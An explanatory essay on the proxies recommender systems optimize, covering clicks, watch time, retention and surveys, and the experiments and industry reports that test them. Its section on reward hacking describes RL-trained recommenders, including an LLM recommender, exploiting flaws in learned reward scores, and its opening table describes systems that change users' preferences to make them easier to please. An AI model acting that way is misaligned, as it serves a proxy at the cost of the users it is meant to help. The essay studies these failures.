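| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep a Bob who was already a believer that way forever | Locks in the preferences he happened to have |
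| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving his preferences beyond that |
| Every possible Bob, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Does nothing | Often forbids everything |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement come closest to the first row. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, and a click from a converted user counts as much as any other.

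Judging a system by people's initial preferences can still leave it with a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Planning further ahead allows slower kinds of influence and gives the system more time to benefit from them. But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

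They conclude that each of the eight criteria either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. The mathematics can't distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence, because the same numbers can describe both. Suppose Bob dislikes opera, and the system plays him enough of it that he comes to love it. His ratings could be identical to those in the conspiracy example, but many people would call this an education. A platform that aims to show people what they value still has to decide whether that means what they valued before they used the feed or what they value after years of using it.

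### Tastes that grow and wear out

After enough repetition, hearing more of the same music stops making the next click more likely, unlike in the renovation example, where every exposure does. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls. A low click rate can therefore mean that a song is bad, that the listener hasn't heard enough of that style yet, or that they have heard too much of it.

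Knight identifies two ways for a recommender to go wrong. The first is impatience, where a platform understands how tastes develop but judges its experiments after a few weeks, even though learning to enjoy a new genre can take years. The second is treating engagement as a measure of fixed quality. Such a recommender stops offering unfamiliar music after a poor first response and keeps repeating what did well. It can become extremely accurate at predicting how quickly listeners will tire of a song under its own schedule, but its data contain no sign that a rest would have restored their enjoyment.

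A less accurate recommender can do better in this model because its mistakes lead it to recommend unfamiliar styles more often and popular ones less often. Too much randomness is harmful, though, because the recommender then loses useful information about what people like. Hip-hop took two decades to become the top-selling music in America, and a more accurate recommender might have cut its rise short in 1978. But this is a thought experiment, and human gatekeepers didn't treat the genre much better. Knight checked the mathematics with a thousand simulation runs and no human participants (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*).

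*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that, in a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, better recommendations increased engagement and moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The paper suggests this happens because a better system can learn more from limited data, so it relies less on general popularity. This counts against the idea that more accurate recommendations must push everyone towards the same hits. The experiment doesn't test Knight's main claim, because plays can spread across more titles overall while each member watches a narrower range and slowly gets bored with it.

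### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

The best field experiments on how feeds change people are about politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied the political effects of chronological feeds tested on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. People with these feeds spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

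Another experiment during the same election reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers specified in advance, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to be good evidence against a large effect over that period. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier studies of YouTube's and Google Search's algorithms also found little sign of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already agree with.

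A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feeds to a language model. The model scored political posts on eight traits, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. One experiment moved posts with at least four of these traits down the feed, and the other added more of them. After three days with unchanged feeds, the re-ranking ran for a week.

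Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization, but the first figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

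Targeting hostile posts may explain why one week of re-ranking had an effect when three months of chronological feeds didn't. Re-ranking removed 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen. The chronological feed reduced incivility on Facebook but also added political content, and these changes may have counteracted each other.

Engagement barely reflected these changes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes or reposts in either experiment. With about 1,250 people, they couldn't have detected the changes of a fraction of a percent that platforms care about, but a team watching an engagement dashboard could easily have missed that its users' feelings were moving in opposite directions.

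### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests another reason for the null results of 2020. Removing an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between participants randomly assigned to switch feeds and those assigned to keep their current one.

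| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | -1.6 |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | -1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | -0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, and a small sample doesn't explain this, since 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes. It had no significant effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

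Part of the explanation seems to be that some people began following conservative activists while using the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher after they had been switched to the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The recommendations had changed whom people followed, and those choices then affected whichever feed they used next.

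This explanation fits the 2020 findings, because the people who lost Facebook's algorithm had used it for years. But the people who chose a chronological feed were somewhat older and more educated than those who kept the default. The results held after the sample was reweighted for such differences, but the groups may also differ in traits nobody measured, such as a desire for control, and reweighting can't correct for those. The result also depends on what X promoted in 2023, and it seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

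All of these experiments also miss any effect of ranking on what people write, as Milli and colleagues say of the 2020 one.

### From attitudes to tastes

The field experiments show that a ranking can change political attitudes in weeks, though many changes to a feed don't. They provide much less evidence about tastes, which matter more for the proxy. Someone can become warmer towards the other party and still click on the same posts. The closest evidence is that X's algorithm changed whom people followed, but following an activist could mean that the user developed a new interest or discovered an account they would always have liked. To tell these apart, researchers could show both groups the same random posts at the end of an experiment and compare what they click on.

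Simulations can't fill the gap, because the size of the effect is something the researcher puts in. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, exposure always increases interest. Carroll and colleagues' users drift towards convenient preferences, and Knight's listeners get bored. Each rule is plausible for some people and some content, and each leads to a different forecast. Even with a single rule, the answer depends on a number nobody has measured well. Here is the renovation example again, with different rates of change:

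| Share of the gap closed by each exposure | Click rate after 10 exposures | After 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.5% | 82% |
| 1% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 83% | Nearly 100% |

A short experiment could easily miss a rise of half a percentage point. But a heavy user might see a thousand posts on a favourite topic within a year, and by then the slowest rate would have had almost the same effect as the fastest rate had after ten posts. A null result over a few weeks would not show whether the effect builds up in this way or fades between visits.

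### Users who train their feeds

The methods described so far treat a click as a sign of what the user likes at that moment. But some users click, or refuse to click, to influence what they see next, which changes what the platform's data mean. Shirali's model shows when this behavior is worthwhile for someone whose impulses and considered preferences conflict.

Suppose a user would naturally open 60% of celebrity gossip posts and 40% of gardening posts, but wants a feed about gardening. She decides to open only one in three of the gossip posts that tempt her, so her click rate for gossip falls to 20%. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks now puts gardening first. The feed has improved by her own standards, but the click rate on her top posts has dropped from 60% to 40%, so a platform that judged by clicks would conclude that it was serving her worse.

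Her attempt to train the feed works only as long as she is right about which signals the platform uses to rank posts. If the platform starts to rank by time spent looking at posts, as X has increasingly done, and she lingers over gossip headlines without opening them, the gossip may come back. The engineers would see a weaker link between clicks and viewing time for her than for most people, and might conclude that the clicks are the less reliable signal.

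Strategic users would also make Carroll and colleagues' method of forecasting preference shifts less reliable. The method assumes a rule that connects preferences to choices, and under that rule a user who avoids gossip strategically looks like one who dislikes it. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule, but users whose choices depend on what they believe about the algorithm would be a harder test.

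Switching to a chronological feed is a simpler way to take control, and about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had done so. This gave them limited protection, since they were the ones who changed their views and the accounts they followed when the researchers paid them to use the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Facebook has a less drastic option that lets users describe in words what they want to see. The gardener could ask for gardening and still open the gossip, although the feed would continue to take her clicks into account as well.

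## Are watch time and retention safer proxies than clicks?

Viewers click on a video before they know whether it is any good, so clicks depend on the title and thumbnail, while watch time depends at least partly on the video itself. Several platforms have moved from clicks towards watch time, and some now optimize directly for retention, in the hope that bad recommendations are less likely to raise these measures.

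### YouTube's switch to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers were training its recommender to maximize clicks, and views were rising fast. Cristos Goodrow, who had just taken charge of search and recommendations, explained the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try another video, and perhaps another. Each failed attempt added a view, so the people who had the most trouble finding the footage added the most views.

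In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared relying on clicks to a camera shop recommending whichever model most people buy. He thought a shop would give better advice if customers came back and told it how much they liked the camera, and watch time was meant to provide that feedback.

Goodrow proposed watch time as the goal in a September 2011 email to YouTube's leaders, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*. On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in recommendations, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Some creators phoned to say that the site must be broken. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. By Goodrow's account, this creator's videos were misleading, so the new reward had made clickbait less profitable in at least one case.

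YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post from that year, says the recommender now favoured videos that would lengthen a person's whole visit, including what they watched afterwards. It reports that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. It treats more viewing as a sign that people are happier, and also mentions that more viewing brings in more revenue and that YouTube wanted to rival television. Business Insider adds that the number of visitors held steady and that watch time then grew 50% a year until 2015.

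The growth in watch time is limited evidence that the videos got better, because once YouTube was selecting for watch time, it should have gone up whether the videos were better or just harder to stop watching. Neither account compares these years of growth with a group of users who kept the old ranking. The steady number of visitors is more informative, since it suggests that the change didn't drive people away. Cunningham and colleagues describe the outcome as a long-term increase in retention and cite Goodrow's 2021 YouTube post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. But that post mentions only the 20% fall in views and gives no figure for retention.

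### When a short test gets the sign wrong

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but that after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In a 2021 post, Goodrow reports that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts go back to Goodrow and both could be right, but his post doesn't mention the early drop that made the change look like a mistake.

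In two Facebook experiments, the early effect on use later reversed. A holdout group with fewer quality rules was more active after a month but less active after two years. Facebook also tried sending some people only a few notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), quoting the company's post, reports that these people's use of Facebook dropped and then gradually rose, and that after a year they were using it more than others.

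| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time instead of clicks | Views down about 20% in a day | Watch time up; visitors steady |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removes quality rules for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
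| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Use down | Use higher after a year |

The reversals likely happen because these changes have a fast effect and a slow one. When YouTube hides a tabloid video, it loses a view that day. The benefit comes only as viewers gradually find the homepage worth opening, which can take months.

Some arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead a launch test. Suppose that both of Goodrow's figures are right, so that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and up 0.5% after eleven. Suppose too that half of the slow effect arrives every four weeks, which is roughly the pace that *Evaluating for the long term* gives for ranking changes on social media. The curve through those two points looks like this:

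| Time since the change | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| Start | -1.4% |
| 2 weeks | -0.75% |
| 3 weeks | -0.5% |
| Just under 6 weeks | 0 |
| 11 weeks | +0.5% |
| Long run | +0.8% |

A team that ran the usual two-week test would see a loss of 0.75% from a change that eventually produces a gain of 0.8%, and a bigger sample would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. The shape of the curve is an assumption, and a slower effect would make the crossing point later.

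The 2012 switch doesn't really show a change of sign, because views and watch time are different metrics, and one fell while the other rose. The quality-rules holdout is the best of the cases. Facebook assigned the users at random and followed them for two years, and the results came out through internal documents and a journalist's book, so the company didn't select them for publication. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later decline or a margin of error. Companies chose to publish the other two cases themselves, and they rarely write about a change that looked good after two weeks and still looked good after a year. The cases therefore establish that short tests sometimes get the sign wrong, but not how often.

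The three real reversals all involve something that gets attention now but uses up goodwill, such as clickbait or one more notification, which suggests that similar changes deserve suspicion. A two-week test of a faster video player is probably less risky. But Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward teams for short-term gains in use, so teams have little reason to wait for longer-term results.

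### Long videos and unchosen ones

According to Tubefilter (2021), a creator asked Goodrow whether it is better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. Total watch time is higher for the longer video (3 minutes against 2.5), but the share watched is higher for the shorter one (50% against 30%). Goodrow sensibly replied that it depends on which video the viewer is likely to find more satisfying, thereby conceding that neither number settles the question.

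This problem, called duration bias, is worst where video lengths vary a lot. A viewer can spend at most 20 seconds on one showing of a 20-second video, however good it is, but might spend a minute on a dull five-minute video while waiting for it to improve. Ranking by the share watched instead favors short videos, because they are easier to finish. In its 2012 post, YouTube mentioned that some creators were already shortening their videos to raise that share, while others were padding theirs to collect more minutes. It advised against both, arguing that the system rewarded long visits and that a padded sketch loses its audience.

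Autoplay can also inflate watch time, because it starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Someone who falls asleep during a documentary can add three hours of watch time after choosing only one video. Correcting for video length doesn't fix this, since a sleeping viewer finishes long and short videos alike.

Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was by then working on a measure called "quality watch time". Goodrow acknowledged in a 2021 post that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks samples of viewers to rate what they watched, and an undated YouTube summary lists viewing time as one of several signals.

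### How Kuaishou corrects for length

Researchers have worked on duration bias in video apps since at least 2022, and recent attempts include *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) and *DADF* (2026). Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly simple correction that the company used on live traffic. The method first sorts the videos in a user's history into groups of similar length, with wider groups for longer videos. When the user watches a new video, the method finds its group and calculates the share of past videos in that group that she watched for no longer than this one. That share is the video's score. Here are two invented examples:

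| | 20-second video | 5-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched | 18 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 90% | 20% |
| Similar videos she watched for no longer | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Raw watch time would rank the five-minute video far ahead. The corrected score ranks the other video higher, because 18 seconds is a lot for her with a video of that length, while 60 seconds is ordinary for her with a five-minute one. Kuaishou then gives a reward of 1 to videos with scores in the top quarter of each batch of training data. Any video she marked with "dislike" gets -1, and the rest get 0.

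The correction removes much of the advantage of length but doesn't fix the other problems. A video that kept a viewer watching out of disgust can still score in the top quarter. And because the score is relative to each viewer's own habits, it would look much the same whether they were glad of their time on the app or regretted it.

Kuaishou tested the full system, which also had a new model architecture, for a week on 5% of its traffic. Compared with the previous version, watch time rose by 1.367%, time in the app by 0.467% and seven-day retention by 0.069%. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the gains were 0.762%, 0.741% and 0.034%. Retention has little time to change in a week, so its small gains don't show that the extra viewing was worthless. The test didn't measure satisfaction, so it doesn't support the report's conclusion that the design links short-term watching to long-term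 satisfaction.

In an earlier experiment, Kuaishou trained the model with this reward only on recommendations from its older system. Watch time rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 5% and shares by 2%. When Kuaishou kept the same reward but added the new model's own recommendations to the training data, comments rose by 6% and shares by 3%. So the effect of a reward depends on the data as well as the formula. In a separate group where the new model handled every request, views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 45%, a drop that the people who had just posted them would notice even if viewers did not.

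### Reward hacking in recommenders

Kuaishou's systems learn by reinforcement learning, so they can learn any behavior that earns reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version, in which the reward came from a second neural network. That network learned from past clicks, long views, likes and other actions to give each video a personal "preference score", and the recommender learned to suggest videos with high scores.

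The second report warns that a recommender trained in this way may exploit quirks in the scoring network without improving anything for users. It argues that rewards based on what people actually did avoid this. That is only half right, because real feedback helps close the gap between predicted and actual engagement but not the gap between actual engagement and value, since an hour of viewing that someone regrets also counts as real feedback.

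Kuaishou's comparison doesn't show that the scoring network failed. On the main app, time spent rose by 0.27% and comments by 15.5% with the network's scores, compared with 0.30% and 0.9% with rewards from real viewing. The company prefers time spent, but a platform that wanted more conversation might choose the network's scores.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) shows more clearly what happens when a recommender exploits a predicted score. It compared several rewards on Amazon shopping data. Two of them, one based on similarity of meaning and the other on an existing recommender's scores, kept rising even as the system got worse at predicting the next item a person chose. A simple reward for predicting the next item correctly didn't have this problem.

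Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, traced part of the cause. They trained a language model to recommend beauty products, using an existing recommender's scores as the reward. They then split each score into the product's average score across all users and the difference between the individual user's score and that average.

| Reward used in training | Different products in first place, across 15,750 users | Users whose next product was in the top ten |
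|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 3.2% |
| Full score minus the average | 1,830 | 8.1% |

The existing recommender did personalize its rankings. When Li and colleagues had it rank the products directly, it put 3,407 different ones in first place. But recommending products that score well with everybody is an easy way to earn reward, and the language model drifted towards them. Subtracting the average removes that shortcut. Kuaishou's correction similarly discounts the watch time a video would get simply for being long.

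Average accuracy hardly moved on this dataset, so anyone who checked only that would have missed the change. But recommendations got worse for people with less common tastes. Across the four set-ups that Li and colleagues tried, the hit rate for users whose next product was only moderately popular fell by between 9% and 56%. The study treats the next product a person chose as the correct recommendation, so, like Kuaishou's real feedback, it addresses only the first gap.

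### What retention captures

Retention seems harder to inflate, because a person who feels cheated by an app can stay away. Ranking by predicted engagement appears to raise retention, judging by groups of users that several platforms have kept on chronological feeds, though the public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite is mostly about how much people use the platforms. In one early Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days with a partly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. Users in a group that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

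Participants in their workshop said that bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a longer comment tends to matter more for retention than a quick tap. A platform that chose its weights to maximize retention would therefore probably rely less on clicks, which is an argument for using retention as a proxy.

Pinterest has built a system around one such deliberate act, saving a picture. *Save, Revisit, Retain* notes that people sometimes come back to a saved picture days or weeks later. The company links each return visit to the earlier save and uses these links to favour items that people are likely to revisit. It reports 0.1% more active users on a service with over 500 million, which is perhaps half a million people if the gain applies to all of them.

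Even this signal is biased, since Pinterest found that people are more likely to revisit aesthetically pleasing topics. Someone who saves instructions for fixing a tap has no reason to return to them once it is fixed, while someone who wants a new kitchen may look at the same photograph every week. If the goal is to be useful, the instructions should count for at least as much as the photograph.

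Netflix has more reason than most to equate retention with value, because its members pay to stay. But subscriptions renew automatically, so some people stay through inattention. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that viewing on Netflix would fall by 12% if it recommended only what was popular, and by 4% if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier. They treat viewing as a good proxy for retention, and so for value to the company. They expect members to benefit from higher retention too, but don't estimate by how much, because that depends on why people watch more.

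### Returning out of habit

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user keeps opening the app even as moreish posts cancel out nearly all of its benefit, and quits only when none is left. The platform can therefore use retention to detect the worst outcome, but not the long decline in benefit that precedes it.

That is also the optimistic case, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If people open it out of habit, they may keep returning even when the visits leave them worse off. *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* describes an experiment that suggests this happens. It reports that deactivating Facebook freed 60 minutes a day for the average person, who spent much of it offline, including with friends and family. People became slightly happier and less anxious, and their overall well-being improved by about 25% to 40%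 of the effect usually credited to therapy. When the experiment ended, they planned to use Facebook much less.

Before the experiment, anyone using retention to measure satisfaction would have counted these people as satisfied Facebook users. But people may not carry out their plans, and the average gain was small, so many may have been better off with the app. Someone can also be happier without Facebook and still need it to hear about a neighbour's funeral.

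A smaller study, *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook*, logged the Facebook use of 58 university students for six weeks to test ways of helping them follow their own intentions. For the middle two weeks, one group saw reminders of their goals, another had the news feed removed, and a control group got a white background. Both interventions helped students stay on task, and those with reminders also scrolled less and made fewer and shorter visits. The sample was small, the interventions lasted only two weeks, and students with essays to write may have more reason than most to avoid Facebook. But these students visited less often because the reminders were working, and a company that judged the reminders by return visits would have removed them.

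## Do surveys and other direct measures of value hold up better?

A company could have avoided that mistake by asking the students whether the reminders helped. Platforms ask similar questions about individual posts and videos, and many now use the answers to rank the feed. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarize did so. According to Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), survey answers give a fuller picture than likes, comments and shares because people mostly answer outside the moment when they first react to a post.

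The main difficulty with surveys is how few answers they produce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. To use surveys in ranking, a platform therefore has to predict the answers for almost all views.

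### From a few thousand answers to a ranking score

The platform chooses views at random and asks the viewers about them. This makes surveys harder to game than likes, because a creator can't decide who gets asked and a few very active users can't supply most of the answers. But the rules for when to ask also affect who gets asked. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers from people who swiped away at once.

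The next step is to correct for who answers. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied this in 2020 at Google, which owns YouTube. Users of a large recommender there answered roughly 2% of surveys, and response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. The usual correction is to weight each answer by one divided by the estimated chance of getting it. In this invented example, a platform shows the same number of surveys after cooking videos as after news videos:

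| | Cooking | News | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers | 1,500 (3%) | 500 (1%) | 2,000 |
| Satisfied, unweighted | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| Satisfied, weighted | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Weighting corrects for cooking viewers answering more often, but not for bias within each group. Suppose satisfied news viewers answer 2% of surveys and the rest answer 0.75%. If only 10,000 of the 50,000 news viewers were satisfied, the platform would get the same 200 satisfied and 300 other answers, but the true satisfaction rate would be 20% instead of 40%. The platform couldn't detect this error from the data, because the viewers whose answers would correct it didn't respond.

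Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one neural network to predict both the rating and the chance that a user would answer the survey. They capped the weights on survey answers because a few very large weights would make the model erratic. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall and fell most among users who rarely answer surveys. It rose slightly among those who answer most often, whose opinions had previously been overrepresented.

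A model then learns to predict answers for every user and video. Meta's models take the main ranking system's predictions, such as the chance of a like, as inputs. The survey answers therefore help determine how much a like or a share should count, which platforms otherwise decide by judgement or guesswork. Kuaishou's engineers worried that the few answers would be outweighed by the clicks and watch times, so they set aside a small group of parameters trained only on those answers. The main model then learns to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying.

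Finally, the prediction enters the value model. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives TikTok's formula, which adds a weighted term for each predicted survey answer to the terms for likes, shares and so on. In the invented feed with a reply weight of 10, post A scored 0.30 and post B, the one that provokes replies, scored 0.45. Suppose a survey model predicts that 60% of viewers would call A worth their time and 20% would say the same of B. With a survey weight of 0.5, A rises to 0.60 and B to 0.55, so A ranks first. With any weight below 0.375, B stays first. Even with survey answers, the platform still has to decide how much engagement to give up for the post viewers prefer.

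### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses a daily random survey to help rank Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The survey asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests, and Meta's engineers reduce the answers to yes or no. They compared a model built from these answers with the rules of thumb Meta had previously used to guess people's interests.

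| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that were found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. The old rules' precision was only modestly better than the 39% that picking videos at random would have given. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rules were. The survey model is clearly better, though more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't match.

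Meta uses the model in the final ranking to give videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and move those with a low predicted match down. The model also helps choose which videos reach the final ranking. Meta says this brings up more niche videos and fewer that are just generally popular.

### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return to it for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. For comparison, they asked other samples of users whether the video matched their interests (58,872 answers) or was worth their time (76,263). Unlike Kuaishou, they also asked about videos that people had skipped.

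Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within each type of content and found that answers to the new question, about returning, had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching. The three questions evidently measure related things, but they differ in how well they predict behaviour. A model that used past activity and other data was right 78% of the time about whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

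Of the three questions, asking people whether they will return is, unsurprisingly, the best way to predict whether they do. That makes it a good proxy for the company's goal of retention, but not necessarily for the user's goals. Somebody who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it could honestly answer "very likely". The other two questions come closer to what users value, but by this test they add little information about who comes back.

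In the live system, a video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the prediction falls. Between the two thresholds, its score doesn't change. The engineers chose these thresholds so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would be correct. The system therefore demotes a fair number of videos that people would have liked to see more of.

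### What the live tests measured

Four companies' systems have now gone through live tests with published figures, if Meta's two count separately.

| System | Survey answers | Use | Complaints and rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, interest survey (over 10 million users) | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings -6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Rule-breaking content -0.34% |
| Meta, intention to return (14 days) | Not given | Sessions per user +0.030% | Reported content -1.36% |
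| Kuaishou (7 days, first of two settings) | "Satisfied" +0.929%, "dissatisfied" -0.652% | Watch time +0.563% | Not given |
| TikTok (after launch) | "Inappropriate" -2.06% | Not given | Reports -1.75%, dislikes -2.57% |

All the results are positive. Until recently there was little public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of none that was clear. Bakhshi and colleagues report a tiny gain in sessions, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Meta's 5.2% gain in engagement is remarkably large for an industry that publishes gains of a few tenths of a percent, and Meta doesn't explain what it counts as total engagement or how long the test ran.

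These tests are much weaker evidence that users are better off. When the companies report survey answers, they use the same kind of question whose answers the model learned to predict, so the results are not an independent check. Otherwise they rely mainly on engagement and retention, which the surveys are supposed to check. Kuaishou's engineers defend their questionnaire by showing that people who answer "satisfied" also engage more than usual, but if the answers always agreed with engagement, there would be no reason to collect them. Complaints are a more independent outcome, but the model for intention to return also takes signs of negative feedback as inputs, which gives it some information that helps avoid complaints.

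Two older Facebook tests come closer to an independent check. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the survey hadn't asked whether posts were true. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook ranked the feed using a model of negative feedback, such as clicking the "X" on a post. The "worth your time" measure, used here as a check rather than a target, rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

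### How far to trust a predicted answer

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. If both follow bell curves, the top 10% of posts by predicted answer would have real answers averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if prediction were perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the answers, because people tap carelessly or are in a bad mood. If half the variation in answers were noise, the predictions would have a correlation of about 0.28 with what users really think, which is still low.

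Several platforms also found that the same survey model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. If its predictions are worse for politics, a survey term would help least with political posts, for which engagement is a particularly bad proxy.

Small changes in a survey's wording can change the answers a great deal. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made someone angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. It is also hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar that hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube tried to spread out the answers with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding", with four of its five options favourable.

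Predicted survey answers also become a new proxy once the platform optimizes for them, because the ranking favours videos with high predictions, including those the model overrates. Because Meta's models rely on predicted engagement, a creator who collects likes without pleasing anyone may also raise the predicted survey answer. New answers from random users can correct the model if the platform keeps surveying and retraining. But more frequent surveys interrupt people more, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists annoyance as one reason platforms often use surveys to gauge general sentiment rather than to optimize feeds.

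Stronger optimization makes such errors more harmful. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explored how to train a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximize satisfaction as measured by surveys. Because there are so few real survey answers, such a system has to rely on predicted ones, and it could exploit errors in those predictions, as the recommenders trained on Amazon data did.

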